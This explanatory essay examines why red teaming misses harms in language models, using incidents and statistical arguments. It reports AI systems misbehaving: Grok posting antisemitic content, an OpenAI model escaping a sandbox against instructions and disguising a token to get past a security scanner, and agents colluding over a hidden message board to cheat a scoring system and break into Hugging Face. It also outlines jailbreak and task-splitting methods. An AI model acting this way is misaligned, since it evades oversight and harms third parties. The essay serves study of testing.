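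Testers could have found the weakness if they had kept conversations going long enough, but doing this by hand takes a lot of time. In Anthropic's 2022 study, testers usually stopped after one to four turns, and a person who wants to cover many topics has good reason to keep each conversation short. A second model, however, can play the user for hundreds of messages. OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work* mentions new evaluations that simulate extended conversations about mental health.

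OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published two months after the admission, describes working with more than 170 mental health experts and reports a 65–80% reduction in unsatisfactory responses. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* adds that, by OpenAI's measure, the updated model was over 95% reliable in longer and more challenging conversations. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test, and a failure rate of even a few percent is serious when the user may be suicidal.

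Some dangers may not be visible in any single conversation. A person might express suicidal intent in one chat and ask an innocent-looking question in another the next day. A red team that starts every session with an empty history cannot find this failure, however long the sessions are. OpenAI was researching the problem in August 2025. It later published a post on short summaries that give ChatGPT the relevant safety context. In that post, it reported that safe responses by GPT-5.5 Instant had improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases, but still described recognising risks that become clear only over time as a difficult, long-term challenge.

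### Grok's instructions in July 2025

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Adolf Hitler and posted antisemitic stereotypes. xAI later apologised and blamed a system update, as Gold reported for CNN in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*.

xAI said it changed some of the software around Grok at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, which unexpectedly brought back a set of old instructions, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The instructions remained live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot on X.

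In the part of its explanation reproduced by Willison (2025), xAI reports that it ran experiments on Grok's instructions and identified three lines responsible for the harmful replies. One described Grok as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI concluded that these lines led Grok to continue in the same vein when a thread already contained hate speech, instead of refusing.

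xAI stated that it observed the undesired responses on the morning of 8 July, less than half a day after the change. The statement it posted that day was slightly different. As CBS News reported, it referred to the time since xAI had "been made aware" of the content, which suggests that people outside the company noticed first. Several X users had already pointed out to Grok that it was attacking a person it had wrongly identified. It acknowledged the error and then carried on making antisemitic comments about her.

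The company's explanation may also be incomplete. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, a PolitiFact article (Czopek, 2025), reports that xAI had deliberately changed Grok's published instructions over the 4 July weekend. The new version told Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". According to *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*, a TechCrunch report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Musk blamed Grok for being too compliant with users, but the historian Angus Johnston rejected the idea that users had simply manipulated it. If the weekend's change contributed, the episode resulted partly from a choice xAI had made openly.

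xAI has said little about how it tested Grok before these changes. Testing the underlying model more thoroughly would not have helped much, because the fault came from instructions added afterwards. Red teaming the changed product probably would have caught it. xAI managed to trace the behaviour to particular lines by experiment, so its staff could evidently provoke it in-house. Testers could have written a thread of extremist posts and asked Grok to join in.

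In practice, developers may not know when a new test is needed. If xAI's account is right, the people who changed the software did not realise that they were also changing Grok's instructions. Automatically testing the model on a small set of hostile threads after every software change would be more useful here than a large annual red-teaming exercise.

### A model that kept looking for a way round

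A case from 2026 is less clear-cut because the model had not been released to the public. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods, which had earlier disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. After evaluating the model, OpenAI gave a limited number of its staff access to it. During this internal use, it did things that the evaluations had not captured.

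In one incident, OpenAI asked the model to work on a public competition for training a small language model in as few steps as possible, and to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The model instead followed the competition's instructions to submit results on GitHub, a public website for sharing code. It was working in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment intended to prevent outside access, but it spent an hour finding a flaw and then published its work. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other competitors had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

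In another incident, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been given. A security scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an access token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them when the program ran, so the scanner never processed the whole token. It wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get round the scanner.

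Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction of this kind, so evaluations designed for them gave little warning about a model that would keep trying for an hour or more. OpenAI noticed the incidents because it was monitoring a small deployment, though it does not report how long the model had been in use by then. It paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work.

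OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company rated all the ones they missed as low severity. In one of these, the model tried to shut down every process it had permission to stop on the machine, but the command had no effect because it timed out. A red team that rated attempts as well as outcomes might have considered this more serious.

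A red team could have caught the general behaviour before internal use began, but only by giving the model a goal it could reach only by breaking a rule, letting it run for many hours, and watching what it did when a restriction blocked it. The team would have been less likely to predict the particular flaw the model found. OpenAI concludes more broadly that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour, so developers should pair testing with limited, monitored use. That conclusion suits a company that wants to release products and learn from the results. But the argument is fairly convincing in this case, because the first users were OpenAI's own employees and the harm was small.

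### The break-in at Hugging Face

The harm in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, came from an internal evaluation rather than from customers' use of a product. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. Hugging Face did not know whose system it was. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that two of its own models were responsible, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that it had not released.

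OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. It had made them less likely to refuse and switched off the filters it uses in its products, to estimate the most they could do. The models worked as agents, which could run code and take other actions towards a goal, but they had no direct internet access. They found previously unknown flaws in a software service in the testing environment, used them to get online, and eventually broke into Hugging Face's servers.

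The best picture of the scale comes from an outside investigation by researchers at METR and Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. About 700 of them took part in the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test's automatic scoring worked so that they could cheat it.

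The test's design contributed to this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models before the incident. These made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. Some appear to have been impossible, and the agents rarely gave up.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity, but on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July after the agents had overloaded the shared service, then repaired the service and resumed testing. The leaders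 who handled that incident did not understand the significance of the message board. Some of the important information never reached the people who needed it, whereas OpenAI's decision-makers had heard the testers' concerns about the GPT-4o update and overruled them.

The agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and OpenAI connected the attack to its own evaluation on 20 July, a day after a new alert. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

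OpenAI believes its ordinary safeguards would have made a large difference. In a test it built afterwards, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt. It also estimates that its current system for monitoring the models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. These estimates are plausible, but OpenAI made them after it knew what to look for, and it had used that knowledge to improve the monitoring methods in its investigation.

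The incident is weak evidence about how the released products behave, because OpenAI had removed much of the protection their users have. It does show that a test of dangerous abilities needs its own safeguards. OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand, but the agents still found new ways out. A better red team could have attacked the testing environment too, ideally using models as capable as the ones OpenAI was about to test there.

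### Why these cases give no miss rate

None of the developers' accounts clearly describes a harm that testers looked for and missed only because it was rare. Such harms almost certainly exist. If a model gives a particular harmful answer in one conversation out of a million, a test of 10,000 typical conversations has about a 1% chance of containing it. Ten million real conversations would produce about ten examples. But the accounts do not report how often each behaviour occurred in ordinary use, so outsiders usually can't tell whether testers looked in the wrong place or were unlucky. While investigating the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also found rare cases of agents communicating in unauthorised ways during training. It found them only in retrospect, so they don't settle the question either. Replaying real conversations can reveal faults that nobody had listed, such as GPT-5.1's use of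 a web browser as a calculator.

Published failures do not show how often red teaming misses harms, because companies seldom publish the harms they catch and fix before release. The miss rate is the number of harms that testing missed divided by the total number of harms, both missed and caught. If a company's tests missed five harms and caught five others, the miss rate is 50%, but if they caught 495 others, it is 1%. OpenAI describes some of the harms it catches in system cards, but in 2025 it published system cards only for big launches. After the GPT-4o episode, it promised to explain the known limitations of smaller updates as well.

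The number of missed harms is also uncertain. Grok posted in public, where anyone could take a screenshot, and Hugging Face had a security team that detected the intrusion and reported it. A person who gets bad advice in a private chat may never realise that the chatbot caused the problem. The failures that become public are therefore likely to be easy to see or to affect somebody with the means to complain. Companies may also become more willing to disclose a failure once a competitor has done so. Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta revealed that their own models had hacked real systems during testing before release.

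Even an outside investigation depends on the company's cooperation. OpenAI chose the dates that Wijk and colleagues could examine and could remove non-public information from their report, though they state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that some of their wording was affected by the risk that a critical report would discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports. With such investigations, outsiders would know more about the failures that come to light. But they could estimate how often testing works only if developers also published the harms they caught, counted by the same rules as the ones they missed.

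## Why testers cannot list every misuse

OpenAI's checks on the GPT-4o update did not cover sycophancy. OpenAI could add it to the list of things to test, but Paul Röttger, one of the GPT-4 red teamers, doubted that such a list could ever be complete. He told Smith (2023), in *'The risk surface is massive'*, that it is "very difficult to predict how these models will be used", because people can ask them to do anything. The argument for his view has six premises, some much stronger than others, and developers can do something about most of them.

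### The number of possible prompts

A language model might have a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, and a prompt of 20 pieces is roughly one sentence. Each position can hold any of the 50,000 pieces, so there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, such prompts. A program that had tried a billion prompts every second since the beginning of the universe would have tried fewer than 10²⁷. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, but ten sensible choices at each position would still leave 10²⁰ prompts, and real prompts are often much longer.

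The number of possible prompts proves little if a model responds similarly to similar prompts. Engineers do not drive every possible combination of vehicles over a new bridge, because they can infer a lot about its response to one heavy lorry from its response to another. Similarly, testing one prompt could show how a model would respond to billions of others.

Spelda and Stritecky (2025) explain in *Security practices in AI development* that even a simple computer program has too many possible paths to test them all, so testers run a sample and predict how reliable the rest will be. The prediction depends on how errors are assumed to be spread over the untested paths, and testers cannot check this assumption by running the sample. They argue that the same problem arises when testers try to predict a language model's future answers.

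The evidence on similar prompts is mixed. In 2024, Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University's policy research centre CSET, entered a red-teaming competition at DEF CON, a hacking convention. He asked an open model to summarise laws that did not exist, and it made up their contents. Eight of his prompts produced this result with high probability. When the judges asked for 20, he changed the names of the invented documents, and the model made up their contents too. In this case, a few tests were a good guide to how the model would respond to a large family of similar prompts. Microsoft's testers similarly found that refusals in English carried over to three other languages.

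When Shea-Blymyer asked the same model for help with a biological attack, it refused, and it refused again when he claimed that he wanted to stop such an attack. But it complied after he changed the language and format of the request without changing what he was asking for. Spelda and Stritecky also cite research in which a program searched for strings of text that, when added to a prompt, made several models comply with requests they would normally refuse. A person would probably read such a prompt as the same request with some nonsense attached.

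These results suggest that testers can generalise more safely from a failure than from a refusal. The tendency to invent facts is a general weakness, so it shows up under many wordings. Refusals learned from examples may not hold for requests that differ from those examples in ways a person would consider trivial. It is therefore fairly reasonable to assume that similar prompts from ordinary users will get similar answers, but much less reasonable to assume this for attackers, because they look for exceptions.

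### Harm that depends on the use

A tester sees the model's answer, but the damage often depends on how somebody uses it. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that the same model could help a novelist or summarise patients' medical records, and that the second use is far riskier. In one operation, Microsoft's testers connected a language model to text-to-speech and speech-to-text software to see whether it could run a scam as a spoken conversation. Many sentences in such a call could equally come from an honest salesperson.

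For some harms, such as working instructions for a chemical weapon, the text alone is enough for a tester to recognise the harm. A company that builds a product for a single purpose knows a good deal about how people will use it, so a hospital can ask doctors to test its record summariser for errors that would hurt patients. The developer of a general chatbot has less to go on, and usually can't tell a novelist from a fraudster. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that a single exchange does not always reveal whether a user is breaking OpenAI's policies, and that the company may have to rely on monitoring and action against accounts.

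Judging the text can also be difficult. In several operations, Microsoft's team could not assess how risky an answer was, even with a language model as judge, and had to ask specialists. Ahmad and colleagues expect this problem to grow because testers will need more knowledge to judge the answers of more capable models.

### Projects divided into harmless requests

A person can also divide a harmful project into requests that each look harmless. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. Some of its components have ordinary uses, so a user could ask for them in separate conversations and combine them afterwards. A filter that examines one answer at a time would have no basis for blocking any of them, and a red team that scores answers the same way could record a series of clean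 results while the model helped to build ransomware.

Dividing a project leaves more of the work to the user, though. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the user must know which components to ask for and how to combine them. In the extreme case, a user who asks only for single letters gets no help, because they must already know the text to put the letters in order. Dividing a project is therefore easiest for skilled programmers, who need the model's help least.

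This objection weakens if the user can learn the overall plan from the model itself, which Glukhov and colleagues think may be possible. It also weakens when a model controls tools such as an email account, because the software may then combine the pieces without any skill from the user. The paper illustrates the problem with constructed examples and does not measure how much time or skill a real attacker would save. Glukhov and colleagues say people will have to assess the practical risk case by case.

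Red teams can partly test for this. The organisers could give an entire project to a tester with limited programming experience, let them use as many conversations as they like, and score the finished product. The test would be slow and expensive, and would cover only the projects the organisers had thought of.

### Attackers who continue after the test

Attackers can keep trying after a red-teaming exercise ends, for as long as the product is available, and they can share what they learn. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that jailbreaks written by hand circulate on online forums much more widely than the mathematically optimised ones that researchers have studied closely. Ahmad and colleagues warn that a jailbreak discovered during red teaming could also help attackers if it became known.

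Defenders can adapt as well. Microsoft red-teamed and repaired its Phi-3 models over several rounds, which Bullwinkel and colleagues call "break-fix cycles". The aim, taken from computer security, is to make an attack cost more than the attacker could gain from it, which defenders can do without foreseeing every attack.

This is a good answer for crimes such as fraud, because a scammer gains little from a chatbot that takes two days to produce an email. It is less reassuring against attackers who would put great effort into a single success, such as a group that wants to build a weapon. In 2025, Bullwinkel and colleagues judged that most models still took little effort to jailbreak. OpenAI's later figures for GPT-6 Astra suggest that jailbreaking has become harder since then, at least for jailbreaks that the company already knows about. Repairs are also much harder to deliver for open-weight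 models, because a developer cannot recall the copies that people have downloaded.

### Systems that change after the test

As Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge, models and products often change after release, so an earlier red-teaming result may understate a risk or describe one that no longer exists. New tools can make an existing weakness more serious. In one Microsoft operation, testers used hidden instructions to make an application run code and extract private user data. The same weakness would have done less damage if the application couldn't run code.

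Further training can undo a model's safeguards. Spelda and Stritecky cite experiments in which fewer than 100 examples were enough to break a model's safety training. Training on harmless examples could also weaken it, so the many customers who adapt a model to their own work may weaken its safeguards unintentionally. Anyone can further train a model they have downloaded, and some companies offer further training of their commercial models as a service. The developer's red team will usually not have tested the resulting version.

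Developers can test again after every change, which is quick and inexpensive with automatic tests built from human testers' prompts. This premise is therefore the easiest of the six to answer, at least when the developer knowingly makes the change. But repeating old prompts mainly shows whether old faults have returned. If a chatbot gains the ability to make purchases, prompts written before then will reveal little about the new risks.

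### What testers are likely to look for

Testers tend to find what their background and instructions prepare them to find. OpenAI staff usually make the first choice of areas to test, because they have seen the early results and know what the model is expected to do. According to Ahmad and colleagues, the company then looks for outside testers who differ in profession, education, gender, age, location and language. For GPT-4, it prioritised the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act autonomously or seek power. It was more concerned with misleading pictures and bias when testing the image generator DALL-E 3. One GPT-4 tester, Röttger, whose company made a tool for detecting toxic content, mainly tried to get the model to produce such content, while specialists in law and chemistry covered their own fields.

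Good testers go beyond what they were asked to find. GPT-4's red teamers discovered that the model could encode and decode text, and OpenAI then built further tests of this ability. So the choice of testers affects what a team is likely to find but doesn't determine it.

Feffer, Qian and colleagues measured the effect of red-teaming instructions in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026). They first reviewed 228 published exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. The instructions varied along 13 dimensions, such as length, the expertise they required and whether they defined harm. They ranged from one sentence to more than 500 words.

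The researchers then simulated red teaming with an AI model as the tester. They started with five real sets of instructions for human testers, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the testing company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. A model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. For physical harm, the least detailed version named only that category, the middle one specified loss of life, and the most detailed named a particular poison.

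The attacking model wrote 100 prompts for each version, and an automatic procedure refined them against each of five open-weight models. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 produced usable results. Another model scored the answers out of ten, and a score of six or more counted as a successful attack.

| Kind of harm in the instructions | Least detailed | Middle | Most detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
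| Physical harm | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological harm | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

More detail reduced the success rate for two kinds of harm, but the most detailed version worked best for psychological harm. Other features of the instructions had larger effects. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they did not. The rate was 15.1% with explicit definitions of harm and 18.7% without them. Medium-length instructions had a lower success rate (14.9%) than short (18.0%) or long ones (19.2%). The main patterns held when the researchers used a proprietary frontier model as the attacker or as the target.

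In a statistical analysis by Feffer and colleagues, changing the kind of harm typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the model under attack. They conclude that the focus of an exercise matters nearly as much as the model it examines. This comparison concerns which harm the instructions name more than how they are worded. All the factors in the analysis together, including the choice of model, explained only about 10% of the variation in results.

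The findings on examples and definitions are weaker than those on detail, because they come from five original texts that also differed in other ways. No human testers took part, and a person might use a definition differently from a model. The success rates also do not show how many different harms each version uncovered. Still, the study is good evidence that the same model can look safer or less safe depending on the testers' instructions. It also suggests that teams can improve their testing at little expense by writing several sets of instructions and comparing the results.

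### The public exercises at DEF CON

Opening a test to the public brings in people whom a company might never have chosen. DEF CON hosted such a test in August 2023. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), a post for the White House, called it the first public event of this kind. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists models from eight organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*, record 2,244 participants and 17,469 conversations. The participants included 220 students from 18 US states.

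Contestants had 50 minutes for 21 tasks, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. They submitted 2,702 attempts for judging. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* reports that the judges accepted 76% of the submissions showing faulty maths, 61% for false geography and 45% for false legal information. The organisers found it much harder to make the chatbots break their own rules. The acceptance rates cover only the attempts that contestants chose to submit, so they overstate how often a typical attempt succeeded.

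The event brought in many more testers than a company would normally recruit, and it drew attention to ordinary errors as well as forbidden content. But the organisers chose the tasks, so the variety of the participants could only partly make up for anything missing from the list. *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024) points out that the exercise covered only text models. A 50-minute session is also unlikely to reveal a fault that develops over weeks. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* values such events as public education, but objects that they let the public examine finished systems without giving people direct influence over systems still in development.

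The 2024 competition, which Shea-Blymyer entered, was more rigorous. Participants received one open model with a filter, along with its model card, which describes the model's abilities and limitations. The card claimed, for example, that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. A single bad answer would not contradict this, so participants had to show that the model failed more often than the card claimed, or that it had a serious flaw the card did not mention. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* calls this focus on process and rigour a step in the right direction.

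Shea-Blymyer's invented laws won the prize for the best single submission because they revealed a whole class of unsuitable uses, and the organisers added a warning about professional advice to the card. Shea-Blymyer got the idea after recalling a lawyer who used ChatGPT for legal research, so the discovery depended on what one participant happened to remember.

On the second day, the organisers began requiring submissions in English because the judges had trouble grading Japanese and Korean. The rule made the grading more reliable, but it excluded the kind of submission that had earned Shea-Blymyer his first reward.

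### What the formal results prove

Two papers from 2023 go further and prove mathematically that certain guarantees are impossible. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P stands for the probabilities that the model gives to different sentences, and P₋ and P₊ for those of the bad and good parts. The number α is the weight of the bad part before anyone enters a prompt. Each sentence has a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The main theorem makes three assumptions:

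- The weight α is greater than zero.
- The bad part's average score never rises above some negative number γ, whatever the prompt.
- The two parts are distinguishable. A sentence drawn from the bad part is on average more probable under that part than under the good one, by more than β on a logarithmic scale, however much text came before it.

If these assumptions hold, then for any small number ε there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. The number of sentences it needs is at most about

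(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4).

Each sentence typical of the bad part makes that part a better match for the conversation so far, which gives it more weight in what the model writes next. Safety training can reduce α, but the formula contains only its logarithm, so the necessary prompt grows slowly as α shrinks. If β is 10, ε is 0.1 and α is about two in a billion, the formula gives 2.4, so three sentences are enough. Making α a million times smaller adds only about one and a half sentences. Choosing the best of sixteen answers, the strongest protection in Anthropic's 2022 study, would add about a quarter of a sentence.

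These values of α and β are within the ranges Wolf and colleagues estimated for Meta's Llama models. In an experiment with one of these models, behaviour deteriorated after roughly as many sentences as the theory predicted. The researchers could not extract the model's bad part, so they instead used a copy they had trained to behave badly. They also tested attitudes such as agreeableness, which any model can express, but no prompt can draw out expert knowledge that a model lacks.

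The theorem covers only the model itself, not filters, account checks or bans. It also does not show how often people would come across such a prompt in ordinary use. A limit on prompt length could in theory provide some protection. If training had removed a behaviour completely, α would be zero and the theorem would not apply.

Glukhov and colleagues study filters that judge the meaning of text. One of their results uses Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour is acceptable under a given rule, unless the rule accepts everything or nothing. A filter therefore cannot correctly classify every program that a model might write. The theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory, so they concede that it does not strictly apply to real ones, but they point to virus detection as evidence that the problem is still hard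 in practice.

Their other result does apply to answers of limited length. It assumes that the model can carry out any reversible transformation of its answer, such as encryption, and that an encrypted harmful answer counts as harmful if the user can decrypt it. For any innocent-looking text, some transformation would produce it from a harmful one. A filter that checks only the answer, with no information about what the user can decode, cannot rule this out, so to be consistent it would have to block everything or allow everything.

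A filter that stops most attackers is useful even if a sufficiently skilled one could get past it. Filters can also examine the request as well as the answer, in which case, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, the strict impossibility result no longer applies. Spelda and Stritecky cite evidence that filtering both can make jailbreaking harder. Models also make mistakes when they transform text, although access to tools can reduce these. Glukhov and colleagues recommend managing the risk with access controls and user monitoring. The two papers give good reasons to distrust a guarantee covering every prompt, but they do not show that a red team will miss any particular harm.

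### Covering kinds of harm

A red team may not need such a guarantee. It could try to cover every important kind of harm and leave most individual prompts untested. For example, a company that wanted to test 20 kinds of harm in ten languages, at five conversation lengths and with four sets of tools would have 4,000 combinations. With some automation, it could test each one many times. OpenAI's planning is similar in that it starts with areas of testing such as cybersecurity, medicine and law.

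This reply defeats the argument from the number of prompts if the model responds similarly to all requests of the same kind, but often it doesn't. In the study by Feffer and colleagues, attacks seeking physical harm from GLM-5.2, one of the five models studied, succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named only the broad category, but about 5% of the time when they specified loss of life or a particular poison. The researchers think that the specific requests triggered strong refusals. A red team that used a notorious poison to represent all physical harm could therefore have judged the model safer than it was. Testers can reduce this problem by including obscure and mild examples of each kind as well as famous ones.

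The list also has to include the right kinds of harm. When new models seemed likely to be more persuasive, Microsoft's red team began working out how someone might misuse that ability, which led it to build its automated scam. Exploring like this can add a category before anyone is hurt, but only if somebody thinks of it. A harmful project split across several conversations may not fit any category until someone looks at them together. Covering kinds of harm is therefore a reasonable plan for dangers that people already recognise, but a much weaker one for those they don't.

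Readers of a red-teaming report can judge its coverage only if they know what the testers were looking for. Feffer and colleagues recommend that organisations publish their instructions to testers, or at least describe them using the 13 dimensions when the exact wording could help attackers.

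## What a test that finds nothing proves

When a red team looks for the right kind of harm and gets only harmless answers, the result is more reassuring if the team made many independent tries and each try was likely to reveal any fault that existed.

Finding a harmful behaviour is more conclusive than finding none. If a model writes working instructions for a weapon and testers can reproduce the answer, they have proved that it can write them. A thousand refusals would not rule this out, because the next prompt might succeed. Testers could conclude only that the model is unlikely to write such instructions often in response to similar prompts.

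### The rule of three

A short calculation gives this limit. Let p be the harm rate, the share of outputs that the testers' scoring rule counts as harmful. If the tries are independent, the chance that all n outputs are harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, testers rule out any rate that would have made a clean result less than 5% likely. The highest rate that remains possible then satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

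Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If a test finds no harmful outputs in n prompts, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of harmful outputs at about 3/n. AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model answers all of them harmlessly, the limit is about 0.58% by this rule and 0.57% by the exact equation, so the model could still produce a harmful output about once in 174 prompts of this kind. If it answers 2,100 prompts harmlessly, the limit falls to 0.14%, or one in 701.

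The 95% means that if the true rate were above 0.57%, fewer than one in twenty such tests would find nothing. The probability that the rate is below 0.57% is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test.

The calculation also assumes that the judge recognises every harmful answer. In Wan and colleagues' comparison, one classifier missed 16 of 26 successful attacks. If the judge missed the same share, the limit for 520 prompts would rise from 0.57% to about 1.5%.

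### How far a clean result should change a belief

The rule of three gives a limit, but a company or regulator may want to know how much more confident a clean result should make them. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from the laboratory of the security firm APIsec, measures this with a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of getting the result if the model has a high harm rate divided by the chance if it has a low one. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio near 0 strongly favours the low rate.

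Kaur compares each harm rate with half that rate, because a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. A model with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 59.4% chance of passing all 520 prompts, and a model with half that rate has a 77.1% chance. The likelihood ratio is 0.594/0.771, or 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should, after the model passes, lower the chance of the higher rate only slightly, from 50% to about 44%.

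The table applies Kaur's formulas to four harm rates. The last two columns give the probability that the model has the higher rate rather than half that rate, assuming a starting probability of 50%.

| Higher harm rate | Chance of passing all 520 prompts | Belief after a clean result | Belief after exactly one harmful output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 7% | 13% |
| 1 in 200 | 7.4% | 21% | 35% |
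| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 44% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 49% | 66% |

A clean result is strong evidence against common faults but almost none against rare ones. Kaur calculates that, for a test of 520 prompts, a clean result changes belief more than a single harmful output does when the higher of the two rates being compared is above 1.33 in 1,000. Below that rate, the harmful output changes belief more.

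This comparison shows how much each result should change our belief, not in which direction. If the rate of harmful outputs is 1 in 100, a test of 520 prompts should produce about five, so seeing only one is evidence for the lower rate. A single reproduced nerve agent recipe is still enough to show that a model can produce one at all.

Testers can also use the formulas to work out in advance how many prompts they need. To keep the chance of passing a bad model below 5%, they need 299 prompts for a harm rate of 1 in 100, 2,995 for 1 in 1,000 and 299,572 for 1 in 100,000. Kaur also derives the required strength of evidence from how bad each kind of mistake would be. If a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times worse than an unnecessary delay, and starts with even odds that the model is safe, a clean result must shift the odds by a factor of 100, which takes 915 prompts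 at 1 in 100 and 92,097 at 1 in 10,000.

Comparing two models is harder still. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, testers would need about 3,679 prompts for each model. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the chance is 22.6%. If a developer reports that a new model is twice as safe on a test of this size, the difference may be due to chance.

Kaur concludes that critics who dismiss safety benchmarks as nearly worthless are overcorrecting. This is convincing for common harms, and the mathematics is old and uncontroversial, as Kaur acknowledges. But the harm rates in the calculations are assumptions. Nobody has reliable estimates of the rate for the most serious dangers, such as help with biological weapons, so testers can't know in advance which row of the table applies. Kaur's claim that some harms are too rare for any feasible benchmark to detect also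 depends on a ceiling of 100,000 independent prompts. Automatic testing can exceed that number, although making so many prompts independent is difficult.

### Similar prompts and repeated tries

People often write many benchmark prompts from one template. A model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the others too, so the later refusals add little information. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect,

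1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ measures how strongly the results within a family are correlated. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives an effective number of independent ones. If AdvBench's 520 prompts came in families of 25 with a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect would be 3.4 and the test would be worth about 153 independent prompts. The rule of three would then give a limit of about 2%. Kaur warns that this shortcut is approximate and recommends statistical models that include the correlation directly, but any positive correlation makes a clean result weaker.

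Sampling several answers to each prompt creates the same problem. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported that the model gave an answer worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. If each prompt counts as one trial, the 95% confidence interval for the harm rate is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five answers per prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the share of harmful answers, which matters more to users. Even so, the card was unusually informative. In a preliminary review of nine documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers for both the harmful cases and the total.

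Repeating a prompt is still worthwhile, because a model that refuses once may have a small chance of complying the next time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 plainly harmful requests to five open-weight models, without any jailbreak. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

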